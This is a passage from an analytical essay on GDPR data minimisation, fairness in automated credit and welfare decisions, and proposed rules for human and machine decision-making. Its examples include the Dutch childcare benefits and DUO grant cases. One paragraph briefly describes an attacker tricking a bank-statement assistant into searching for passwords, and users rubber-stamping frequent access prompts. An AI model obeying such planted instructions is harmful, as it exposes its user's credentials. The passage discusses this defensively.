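Staab and colleagues found no standard way to measure how well such methods work, and no agreement on how to weigh accuracy, privacy and fairness against each other. A bank that wanted to prove compliance would have to choose its own test and defend that choice.

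### A model without a purpose

The minimum amount of data depends on the task, and the developer of a general-purpose model can't list the tasks in advance. The developer could measure how well the model predicts the next word, but then almost any new text would count as necessary. It could instead test the model on a broad set of tasks and stop collecting data when the scores level off. That limit would be more useful, but people would still use the model for tasks the tests left out.

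Developers also collect too much text to check each item. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, point out that the large web collections used to train these models contain a lot of personal data, and that such data remain personal under the GDPR even if anyone can read them online. Developers can filter out phone numbers and email addresses fairly mechanically, but a forum post about a neighbour's divorce is much harder to recognise as personal data.

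Sensitive data make bulk collection legally riskier still. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that when a firm collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. Read strictly, the ruling would cover almost any large collection of web pages, which helps explain why the Council's proposed Article 88bis comes with an exception for sensitive data that end up in training material by accident.

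### When the model remembers

A bank can delete an applicant's file after training a conventional scoring model, and the model usually retains little trace of her. Large language models, however, can store parts of their training text and repeat them. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that such models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. Memorisation is more common in larger models and for passages that occur many times.

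Developers can't simply switch off memorisation, because a model has to retain some facts to be useful, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. It stores facts about people in the same way.

Removing duplicate passages should help, since repetition encourages memorisation. But Staab and colleagues note that if the developer cuts the dataset and keeps the total amount of training the same, the model sees each remaining passage more often and is more likely to memorise it. The cut then protects the people whose data was removed but increases the risk to those still in the dataset.

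Deleting a fact afterwards is also difficult. Nolte and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open language model, to change its answer to a question about the surname of the American president. The edited model gave the new answer to that question but still gave the old one to a related question. If a person asks a developer to erase her address, a model edited to remove it from one answer may therefore still output it in response to other questions.

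European regulators have disagreed about whether an AI model counts as personal data. The Hamburg and Danish authorities said it does not, because training turns text into abstract numerical weights. Nolte and colleagues reply that encoding is irrelevant, because an MP3 file of someone's voice is personal data too, although nobody can understand it without software. Their argument is stronger wherever a user can get someone's details by asking the model for them. That doesn't mean every model contains data on everyone in its training text, since most passages leave no recoverable copy.

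If a model contains personal data, anyone who stores or shares the model is processing those data. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers could have legal duties towards the people whose data it contains, even if they have never applied for a loan.

### Facts that nobody collected

A firm can obey a limit on collection and still infer the missing facts, as the hypothetical Indian lender did when its agent guessed customers' gender from their names and addresses. A bank using a conventional scoring model can at least look for columns that act as proxies for other facts, but it can't list everything a general-purpose model might infer. If an officer pastes an applicant's email into such a model and asks for an assessment, the answer may rest on guesses about the applicant's age, health or origin that nobody requested.

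Minimisation helps somewhat, because the model can infer less from three figures than from a long personal letter. But the bank also needs a limit on what it may infer and use. Purpose limitation could provide one if regulators apply it to inferences.

### Assistants that need to look around

AI assistants raise the opposite problem to training, because the purpose is clear but the necessary data are not. Suppose a customer asks her assistant whether she can afford a loan. It would need her income and rent, and perhaps an email from her landlord announcing an increase. The assistant can only find such an email by searching her messages, most of which will turn out to be irrelevant.

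Developers can partly solve this problem by keeping personal documents in separate storage and retrieving only the passages a request calls for. They then don't need to train the model on those documents. Staab and colleagues treat this as a form of minimisation, but report that none of the methods they reviewed for assistants offers a formal guarantee. Finding the smallest sufficient context for each request is still an open research problem.

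The customer's risk also depends on everything the assistant can open, not just what it normally reads. An attacker could trick an assistant that usually looks only at her bank statements into searching for passwords. She would be better protected if the assistant had to request access to her mailbox separately and lost it when the task ended. But when requests are frequent, people tend to approve them without much thought, as Anthropic's testers did.

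Data minimisation can still apply when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI model for a specific purpose, even though the developer may not be able to name a narrow purpose during training. For example, a bank that wants a summary of an applicant's missed payments can give the model her payment record and leave out a letter about her illness.

### The European regulators' test

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that ordinary queries could produce such data, even unintentionally.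 Regulators must judge each case on the developer's evidence.

The board also accepts that developers may rely on legitimate interest, but they must state the interest clearly and precisely. One possible example it gives is developing a conversational agent to assist users. That aim is much broader than deciding on loans, so the board evidently doesn't consider a general assistant too vague to qualify.

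Minimisation applies at the next step, where the developer must show that using the data serves the interest and that there is no less intrusive way to serve it. The board tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data and whether it is proportionate. This resembles the optimisation problem, but the board sets no tolerance for lost performance, so a developer could argue that any weaker model fails to serve its interest, and a regulator could reply that a slightly weaker one would do.

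The opinion leaves two important gaps. It doesn't analyse when a firm may reuse data collected for another purpose, although that question arises whenever a developer trains on old posts or customer records. The board also considers that breaking the law while training a model should not affect the model's later use if the developer then makes it truly anonymous. Regulators can still punish the breach, but the developer may keep the model.

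If personal data remain in the model, a firm that adopts it has to make appropriate checks, for instance on where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The firm can't assume that its supplier has already made these checks.

Privacy International took a harder line in its *PI submission to EDPB on AI models*, arguing that developers had trained AI models without an adequate legal basis and that the models could not uphold people's rights. It said governments must not permit such technologies merely for the sake of innovation. On this view, the difficulty of applying minimisation to web-scale training is a reason to restrict the training, whereas Lobel would treat it as a reason to reconsider the rule. Both sides could accept all the technical evidence and still disagree.

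### Is the GDPR incompatible with big data?

The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in 2017 that data minimisation conflicts with big data analysis. The conflict is clearest when analysts search existing records for unexpected patterns. They can't state in advance what they will find, so they can't limit the data to what the finding requires. If a bank discovered by chance that customers who pay their phone bills early also repay their loans, it must have looked at phone bills before it had a good reason to.

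Michèle Finck, a lawyer, and Asia Biega, a computer scientist, were more hopeful in a 2021 article on reviving purpose limitation and minimisation. According to Leysen and colleagues, they discussed how hard it is to apply both principles to profiling and automated decisions. They also called for research into what "necessary" means in practice and into techniques for using less data. For systems with a fixed task, later experiments support their optimism. Even a firm that starts with a huge dataset can often identify the parts it doesn't need.

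Zarsky's argument is stronger for open-ended research and for training general-purpose models. Still, some large-scale analysis can be lawful even if the approach that uses the most data conflicts with data minimisation. The bank could study phone bills with the consent of a few thousand customers, or in a form that doesn't identify them, and request the data more widely only if the pattern held. It would learn more slowly and might miss patterns that appear only in much larger groups.

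### Who pays for using less?

Minimising data takes computation. In the study by Leysen and colleagues, the most effective method ran the EASE model about 6,300 times per user to find the smallest history that preserved 98 per cent of the model's quality on the Netflix data. A slower method took about 33,000 runs and removed less data. The models tested were small and produced an answer almost instantly. If each run cost one cent, as it might with a large language model, the better method would cost about 63 euros per person.

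But a firm doesn't have to repeat this search for every customer. It can test a sample and settle on a simpler rule that removes less data. Staab and colleagues add that careful reduction can lower storage and computing costs, and sometimes improve a model by removing irrelevant material. Ignoring data minimisation can also be expensive, since fines connected with it have reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

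Much of the expense is organisational. Hoofnagle and colleagues described in 2019 how firms had to audit the data they collected, check their suppliers and write limits on data use into contracts. They expected the GDPR to favour companies that deal directly with customers over advertising firms that obtain data from others. They also predicted that some businesses would use more data, because the audit would show them how useful their records were. If they were right, a firm's spending on compliance is a poor guide to how much it has reduced its data use.

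The difficulties that firms report therefore need sorting, because "we can't" sometimes means "it would cost us something".

| Aim | Can a firm achieve it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Use much less data for a fixed task with a small loss of quality | Often | Someone has to choose the tolerance and pay for the tests |
| Use much less data with no loss at all | Rarely with a strong model | Nearly every item adds something |
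| Find the smallest possible dataset | Not for realistic systems | There are too many combinations to try |
| Choose the less intrusive of two equally useful datasets | Yes | The firm must measure privacy, not only size |
| List every use of a general-purpose model before training | No | Users decide many of the uses later |
| Remove obvious identifiers and duplicates from training text | Largely | Filtering costs money and misses some items |
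| Guarantee that a general-purpose model has memorised nobody's data | Not with current methods for models trained on web text | Some memorisation is part of how the models work |
| Limit what a general-purpose model receives for one particular decision | Yes | Staff must select the relevant documents |

Data minimisation is mostly achievable for the bank's scoring model, so the bank would have a weak excuse for keeping six kinds of data without testing whether two or four would do. A developer of a general-purpose model has a better excuse for not naming every use in advance, but it should still filter its training text, test what personal data the finished model might reveal, and explain why a smaller collection would not have been enough.

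## Does limiting data make automated decisions less fair?

Limiting data can make automated decisions less fair. A bank that doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to can't tell whether it treats those groups equally, and a model that has only sparse records about some people makes worse predictions about them. But the same data also let an organisation single out a group, as the Dutch tax authorities did with parents without Dutch citizenship. An organisation can often keep the two uses apart, because it needs group data to check a system for bias, but the system itself may not need that data to make decisions.

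### An average that hides a sixfold gap

Suppose 1,000 people who would repay their loans apply to the bank. Of these, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B, an ethnic minority.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Rate of wrongful refusal | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |

Without group labels, the bank could at best work out the right-hand column, which would show the same 7.5 per cent if the bank treated both groups alike. Group B is too small to affect the average much. If a new version of the model cut group A's error rate to 4 per cent and left group B's unchanged, the overall rate would fall to 6.6 per cent. The bank could report an improvement even though group B's error rate had risen from six times group A's to seven and a half times.

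Data minimisation allows organisations to record group membership when they check for discrimination, because the check requires it. The main obstacle in Europe is the separate rule on special-category data, which covers ethnic origin but not age or gender. A bank can therefore compare its treatment of men and women without much legal difficulty. To compare ethnic groups, it needs an exception, such as the AI Act's permission to use sensitive data to counter bias.

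Group labels let the bank find out that it refuses group B more often. They aren't enough to tell whether this is also true among applicants who would have repaid, because the bank rarely learns which of the people it refused would have done so.

### Why deleting ethnic origin may change little

A model that leaves out ethnic origin can still mark down one ethnic group more often than another if it uses a proxy, a variable that stands in for the missing one. For a bank, the applicant's district could be a proxy. Suppose 70 of the 100 applicants in group B live in the east of the city, compared with 90 of the 900 in group A. If the model marks down everyone from the east, it marks down 70 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A. An employee who read through the files might not notice, because most of the people marked down, 90 out of 160, belong to group A.

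Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where students who lived away from their parents could get a grant, and some claimed it falsely. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO used a simple formula to decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the formula gave higher risk scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived near their parents. Ethnic origin was not among these factors, but the formula flagged students with a non-European migration background more often. This went unnoticed for over ten years, during which DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

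The Dutch data protection authority found that the risk factors rested on "experience and common sense" without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. DUO selected and checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced 61 million euros in compensation.

Under EU law, a neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The Court of Justice found that a Spanish pension rule indirectly discriminated against women because it treated part-time workers differently, and more than 80 per cent of them were women. An organisation can defend such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A link between living near one's parents and falsely claiming to have moved out is plausible, but DUO had never shown that its formula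 was justified.

Deleting an attribute can still make decisions fairer. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, the gender gap in the professionals' choices disappeared when they received advice from a model that did not use gender or nationality. Whether deletion works depends on what the remaining variables reveal about the deleted attribute, and testing that requires group labels.

### Thin files and noisy scores

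Labels can reveal a gap without showing its cause, which may be that the bank knows less about some applicants than others. A credit bureau has plenty of evidence about someone with a mortgage, two credit cards and fifteen years of payments, but very little about someone who opened her first account last spring.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how much this matters in American mortgage lending. They used the credit files of 50 million people and inferred from names and addresses which of them belonged to a minority. To judge the credit risk of refused applicants, they checked whether these people later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans.

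They then measured a widely used credit score's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who defaults as riskier than a random person who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts.

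A noisy score can harm reliable borrowers even if it isn't biased against them. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the lender combines the applicant's score, s, with the average for her group, μ:

belief = (h·s + h₀·μ) / (h + h₀)

Here h is the precision of the score, which falls as its errors grow, and h₀ is higher when the members of the group are more alike. Suppose the bank accepts anyone it rates at 60 or more, the group average is 50, and a reliable applicant scores 80. If h and h₀ are equal, the bank rates her at 65 and accepts her. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the typical error in the score is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. With errors that much larger, the bank would rate her at about 55 and refuse her with the same score. If the group average were above the cut-off, the larger errors would instead help weak applicants get loans.

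Blattner and Nelson also tried several ways of closing the gap in accuracy.

| What they changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trained a separate model for each group | Almost none on the accuracy gap |
| Gave minority and low-income applicants more weight in training | Almost none on the accuracy gap |
| Added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often leave out | No reduction in the accuracy gap |
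| Simulated scores that were equally precise for all groups | Cut the gap in approval rates by up to half |

The first three changes were actually tested on credit data, while the last assumed the problem did not exist in order to estimate its effect. Differences in what the files contained, such as few accounts or a past default, explained about half of the accuracy gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no past defaults. This may be because their incomes are less stable, in which case their future would be harder to predict even with a complete record of their past.

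These results support Lobel's claim that poor records make decisions less fair, but they don't show that data minimisation is the cause. The files date from 2009 to 2017 and come from a country without a general law like the GDPR. Many were thin because people had borrowed little, and someone who can't get a loan today will have fewer repayments to show the next lender. Adding whatever data are available won't necessarily help, as the payday loans show.

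American law forbids lenders to use ethnic origin in credit models. Blattner and Nelson found that lifting this restriction would improve accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with the failure of separate models. In this market, group labels were therefore much more useful for measuring unequal treatment than for making predictions.

### Does privacy outrank other rights?

Lobel objects that the law privileges privacy. Debates about data usually weigh privacy against convenience or lower prices, so privacy looks like the only fundamental right at stake. In her view, it often has to be weighed against equality and health too. She points out that the GDPR lists harms that can come from processing data, such as identity theft and discrimination, but none that come from failing to collect data.

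She adds that privacy has often protected people who already had power. Feminist scholars have argued that the privacy of the home hid domestic abuse from the state. Secrecy about pay helps employers, because a woman who doesn't know what her colleagues earn can't tell that she is underpaid.

Lobel therefore treats being left out of data as a harm in itself, and she bases her proposed right to fuller datasets on this. In one of her examples, a city plans road repairs using reports from a phone app that detects when its user hits a pothole. The city will neglect streets where few people have the app, even though nobody has misused any resident's data. She also cites studies suggesting that bans on asking job applicants about criminal records or past pay may widen the gaps they were meant to close, for instance if employers who can't ask fall back on stereotypes.

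Lobel is right that missing data can do harm, and a regulator who considers only the harms of collecting data will overlook this. But privacy has less priority under the GDPR than she suggests. Under its recitals, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other rights. A bank can break the GDPR's data minimisation rule by using too little data as well as too much.

Several of her examples also call for little personal data. The city could find the potholes by sending out a van with a sensor, without tracking anyone's phone. An employer can publish average pay by gender and ethnic group without naming anyone. Credit is a harder case, because a lender can't judge applicants on their own record without seeing it.

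### More data about the wrong thing

Fuller data can't correct a model that predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined the best-known example, an algorithm that American health providers used to pick patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. As *Promoting racial equity in digital health* explains, less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, so sicker Black patients got the same risk score as healthier white ones.

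Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to doctors and costs 10,000 dollars a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs 7,000. A system that ranked patients by a perfect forecast of their costs would place the second patient lower. Adding millions of records would bring her forecast closer to 7,000 dollars, but she would still rank below the first patient.

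According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, correcting the bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

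This case is often used against the idea that more data makes algorithms fair, but it also supports part of Lobel's argument. The researchers could find the bias only by comparing equally ill Black and white patients, which required data on race and health. The developers had enough data to predict costs but needed a better measure of illness.

### Dutch citizenship: yes or no

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the strongest evidence that data about a group can be used against it. Parents receive these benefits in advance and must repay any surplus. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax authorities introduced a model in 2013 that scored applications for the risk of errors. Its several dozen risk factors included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores.

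The system approved low-risk applications automatically and sent those with the highest risk scores to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster. This put a human in the loop, but the system gave the civil servant no reason for the score. The authorities stopped the family's payments during the review. A missing signature could be enough for them to reclaim everything they had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. If they labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded 3,000 euros, they also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

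Officials also used nationality outside the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Even if everyone in the alert had been guilty, at least 97 per cent of the people investigated had given no cause for suspicion beyond their nationality.

The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty reasonably rejected this, since a model that scores people by whether they are Dutch distinguishes them by nationality. The cabinet had already admitted that the authorities were more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. It resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

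If the Dutch tax office had obeyed data protection law, it would have lacked some of the data it used to discriminate. It should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority fined the office 2.75 million euros and said that data minimisation required it to delete the data. The state secretary for finance had accepted the authority's findings, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

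Minimisation alone would not have been enough, because an agency sometimes needs a person's nationality to decide whether she is entitled to a benefit. The wrong then lies in reusing it to estimate whether she is cheating, which purpose limitation and discrimination law address. The tax office also kept a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that the authority fined the office another 3.7 million euros and found that it had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists breaches of the rules on purpose limitation, accuracy and storage among the violations.

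The data explain only part of the scandal. They influenced whom the authorities investigated, but harsh repayment rules ruined families, and those rules would also have hurt people picked at random. The number of victims is also uncertain. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC that found at least 20,000 parents who received compensation were not victims.

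The two Dutch cases seem to call for opposite remedies.

| | Childcare benefits | Student grants |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system use nationality or origin? | Yes, as a risk factor | No, but other facts stood in for it |
| What went wrong with the data? | Officials kept and used data they should not have | Nobody had reliable figures on students' origins |
| What would have helped? | Deleting second nationalities and keeping citizenship out of risk scores | Comparing how often the formula flagged each group |

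An agency could use both remedies. It could keep origin out of its risk scores and away from its investigators, while someone else checks the results for each group.

### Who bears the risk of fuller data?

Lobel worries about people missing from the records, but the same people may be overexposed in other records. A low-income parent can be refused a loan because her credit file contains too little, and investigated because her welfare file contains so much. More credit data could help her, but more welfare data could put her at greater risk of investigation.

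The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that welfare fraud algorithms in Denmark and France also assigned higher risk based on nationality or low income. In Denmark, Amnesty warned that such systems could lead to excessive monitoring of benefit recipients and discrimination against them, according to Fortune's *Denmark’s renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

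The law professor Woodrow Hartzog (2024) distrusts promises that more data will help the people it describes. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, he predicts that companies will take all the data they can and that people will get used to it. The lie in his title is the claim that companies do this for everyone's benefit. He mentions one Facebook user about whom nearly 48,000 companies had supplied data. He thinks rules that limit only the use of data are too weak, because collecting data already gives an organisation power over people.

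Hartzog's argument is a good reason to reject fairness as a general justification for collecting data. A bank could ask for browsing histories to help people with little credit history, then use the data to sell insurance. The argument is weaker against a narrow check in which the bank never sees the sensitive data. It also doesn't help reliable borrowers with little credit history, whom the bank refuses whatever its motives.

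### Measuring bias without giving the bank the labels

The student grant case is an example of such a check. After people raised concerns, DUO asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for figures on students' origins. The office supplied totals for each combination of education, age and distance from parents, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. DUO and the outside auditors could compare the groups without learning where any individual student came from.

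Before they had official figures, investigators relied on surnames and estimates. According to the Amsterdam university newspaper Ad Valvas, the official figures showed a somewhat worse disparity than the estimates had. Guessing origin from names takes little effort and requires no new data collection, and Blattner and Nelson found that their version, which also used addresses, matched borrowers' own descriptions well. But guessing can misclassify people, and it amounts to creating sensitive data about them without asking.

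Holstege and colleagues tested a tool that uses no group labels. It sorts people into clusters that the system treats differently, and experts then work out who is in them. The researchers applied it to 214,599 students from 2014, then used the official totals to estimate the make-up of the clusters.

| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
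| Mostly lived far from parents, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often in vocational education and near parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The tool did find the disadvantaged group. But it clustered students using the same three facts as DUO's formula, so it unsurprisingly grouped those with high-scoring traits together. The final column, which came from the statistics office, turned a description of the formula into evidence of possible discrimination. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, who must still judge whether a difference is unlawful.

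The official totals were only enough to examine how often the formula flagged each group. DUO had established whether the grant was justified for just 3,179 students, too few to fully compare how often each group was wrongly suspected. An outside body that holds the group labels can't provide those missing outcomes.

The bank could similarly send its decisions to a trusted body, which would match them with ethnic origin and return only the rates for each group. Alternatively, it could ask applicants for their origin on a separate form, store the answers where neither the model nor the loan officers could access them, and delete them after the audit.

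| Method | Main advantage | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A statistics office holds the labels | The bank never sees anyone's origin | Requires an office with suitable records, and totals conceal small groups |
| The bank keeps labels for audits only | It can examine individual errors | Staff might misuse the labels, and applicants may refuse to answer |
| Auditors infer labels from names and addresses | Nobody has to be asked | Wrong guesses can distort the gap |
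| Auditors look for clusters without labels | No sensitive data are needed | Somebody must still find out who is in each cluster |

Small samples limit all these methods. If only 20 of the 100 reliable applicants in group B answered the bank's form, and the bank had wrongly refused 6 of them, the true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly lie between 12 and 54 per cent. If group A's rate is 5 per cent, that would probably be enough to reveal a problem, but not to measure whether a new model had reduced group B's rate from 30 to 20 per cent. People who distrust the bank may also be the least likely to answer, which would distort the result even in a larger sample.

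A body needs more than public status and a legal duty to protect data before it can be trusted with ethnic labels. The Dutch tax office had both and still misused the data it held. A body that holds these labels should therefore have no power to grant loans, pay benefits or investigate fraud, and the law should bar it from passing individual labels to organisations that do these things.

The audit shows that the bank wrongly refuses 30 per cent of reliable applicants in group B, but it doesn't identify which refusals were wrong. To narrow the gap, the bank could invite applicants with thin files to submit rent receipts, or have an officer call them before it refuses them, and then repeat the audit to check whether the rate has fallen.

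## What rules have been proposed instead?

Some critics propose a right to have a machine make the decision. Others would bar public agencies from using an algorithm until they have shown that it works. Still others would keep human reviewers but give them a defined job and test whether they can do it. These proposals differ mainly in who must produce the evidence, and when. For personal data, the main alternative is to regulate what organisations do with data instead of how much they collect. Regulating use offers little protection if someone steals the data or the rules change.

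### A right to the machine's decision

Lobel proposes a right to an automated decision, and a duty on organisations to provide one once a machine gives better results than people. If the bank's model wrongly refused fewer reliable applicants than its officers did, an applicant could insist on a decision by the model, and no officer could overrule it.

Regulators could impose such a duty. The American aviation and drug agencies, for example, could require a system once it proved safer for travellers or patients. Courts could also impose the duty by treating a failure to use the better system as negligence. Lobel mentions a milder duty that already exists. American states require doctors and pharmacists to consult databases that identify people who obtain or prescribe too many drugs, but leave the decision to them. A bank could similarly be required to run a model but not to follow it, though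 its officers might then override the model when it was right.

Somebody must show that the machine is better before the right can apply. An applicant can't do this, because the bank holds the records. Lobel wants more public oversight and better methods for comparing people, machines and newer machines, but she hasn't said how much better the machine would have to be or who would certify it. In her later essay, she concedes that "we have not even begun to conceptualize" the legal design.

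These gaps are the proposal's main weakness. A ban on overrides would stop even the best officers from correcting the model. The model might also become less accurate in a recession, when past repayments are a poor guide to future ones. A duty to automate would therefore need an expiry date or regular retesting, and the bank would have to keep enough capable officers to take over if the model failed.

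Lobel fears that American courts could use the "major questions" doctrine to strike down agency rules that require automation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs specific authority from Congress to decide such a question.

Another of her positions makes the right harder to use. She opposes a general right to know that AI made a decision, because disclosure can make people distrust a system irrationally. But an applicant who doesn't know whether an officer or a model refused the application has no reason to ask for a decision by the other.

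### A right to a machine that works

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Under this right, a tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the common standards of its industry. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that a score's forecasts match what happens, so that about 7 in every 100 people given a 7 per cent risk of default do default.

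The right would apply only where a machine is suitable. Huq excludes decisions with a moral element, decisions with too little past data, and decisions where nobody can define what the machine should predict. One of his examples is software that evaluates teachers, which critics say lacks a sound measure of what a teacher contributes.

This approach has an advantage over human review because a successful claim could lead the bank to fix the model for everyone. Huq accepts that many tools governments use are highly flawed, and he wants the law to give agencies a reason to correct them.

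An applicant would struggle to prove a violation of this right, because poor calibration shows up only across many decisions and she sees only her own. If the model overstated the risk of people with short credit histories, she couldn't discover this from her refusal letter. A regulator would need to test the model, or a rule would need to require the bank to publish its results.

The industry standard could also be too low. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used American credit score was less accurate for minority applicants, so a lender could follow common practice and still treat them worse. Statistical calibration is not enough either. If 4 per cent of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a risk of 4 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who gets a loan. Huq calls his idea tentative and leaves a fuller account for later work.

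### Proof before use

Green would require government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", such as a ban on facial recognition by the police. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and whether rigorous tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
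|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

The bottom-left case is close to what Lobel wants, and Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse. But he would keep people in charge until the agency had proved its case.

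He applies the same standard to human oversight. An agency that promises oversight would have to show by experiment that people can provide it. It could first test members of the public in a laboratory, then the staff who would do the work. After launch it would monitor the staff, for instance by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

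*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that would probably have failed such a test. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. When a person reviewed the case, 44 per cent were wrong. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

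Even if the reviewers account for the whole difference, nearly half of the accusations they let through were false. The settlement added a person to the program, but Green's rule would have required Michigan to repair or abandon it.

The weakest point of Green's proposal is its heavy reliance on experiments. Reviewers see far more errors in a laboratory than they would at work, so success in the laboratory may not carry over. Public approval may also fail to protect unpopular groups, since a council might readily approve a harsh system for detecting benefit fraud.

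Waiting also has a drawback, because while an agency tests its algorithm, officials continue to make decisions that nobody has tested as thoroughly. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways. That is true, but the agency should have to compare those reforms with the algorithm as well.

### Giving the human a job

Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide. They object that lawmakers require a human without saying what her role is, which makes it impossible to tell whether she succeeds. They list nine possible roles, and the table shows five of them at the bank.

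| Role | What the officer does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Reopens a wrongful refusal | Evidence and the power to change the result |
| Provide resilience | Stops the model when refusals suddenly double | A stop control and another way to decide |
| Justify | Explains a refusal to the applicant | Insight into the model, but not the power to reverse it |
| Slow things down | Holds each refusal for a day | Time |
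| Keep a job | Sits at the end of the process | Only to be there |

The other four roles are to protect people's dignity, take responsibility, stand in for human values, and help customers use the system. One officer can have several roles, and those roles may conflict. For example, a bank might accept less accurate decisions because it thinks applicants deserve a human, and it should say so.

One proposal is that the law should state the human's role in an algorithmic decision or make the organisation declare it. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for firms that describe the role well, and fines or a presumption of bad faith for firms that refuse or mislead. The organisation would then have to show that the person in that role has the powers it requires.

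California's debate on self-driving trucks shows why it could be useful to make legislators choose a role for the human. In 2023 the governor vetoed a bill requiring a human safety operator, and in 2024 he vetoed a nearly identical one. According to Lobel, supporters presented the 2023 bill both as a safety measure and as protection for the state's 60,000 truck drivers. Protecting jobs only requires that an operator be employed, but safety requires one who can take over in time. Having to choose a role would have made legislators debate those aims separately.

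Crootof and colleagues also want the law to regulate the whole system around the person. American rules for automatic train control do this in detail. Designers must give the operator adequate warning before she has to act, explain what the system is doing, and use no more than seven colours in its messages. The nuclear regulator's guidelines on control room design are 563 pages long.

Rules like these are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues concede that they may be less justified where failures don't injure or kill people. A clear role also doesn't guarantee that anyone can perform it. The bank can tell an officer to correct errors and give her the power to do so, but she will still fail if nothing in the file reveals them.

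### Letting people contest the result

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and the legal scholar Jennifer Urban argue for an individual right to challenge automated decisions. They base it on due process, the principle that an authority must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something from them. They want this right in addition to rules for whole systems, because those rules may do little for a person misjudged by a generally good system.

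Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by how precisely the law sets out the procedure and whether it also specifies when the person should win. If the law only requires a bank to "allow applicants to contest", the bank could set up a web form and reject every complaint. A more precise law might require an answer within ten days, and a new decision if the applicant shows that a recorded missed payment never happened. The more precise law is easier to enforce but may not cover an unusual complaint.

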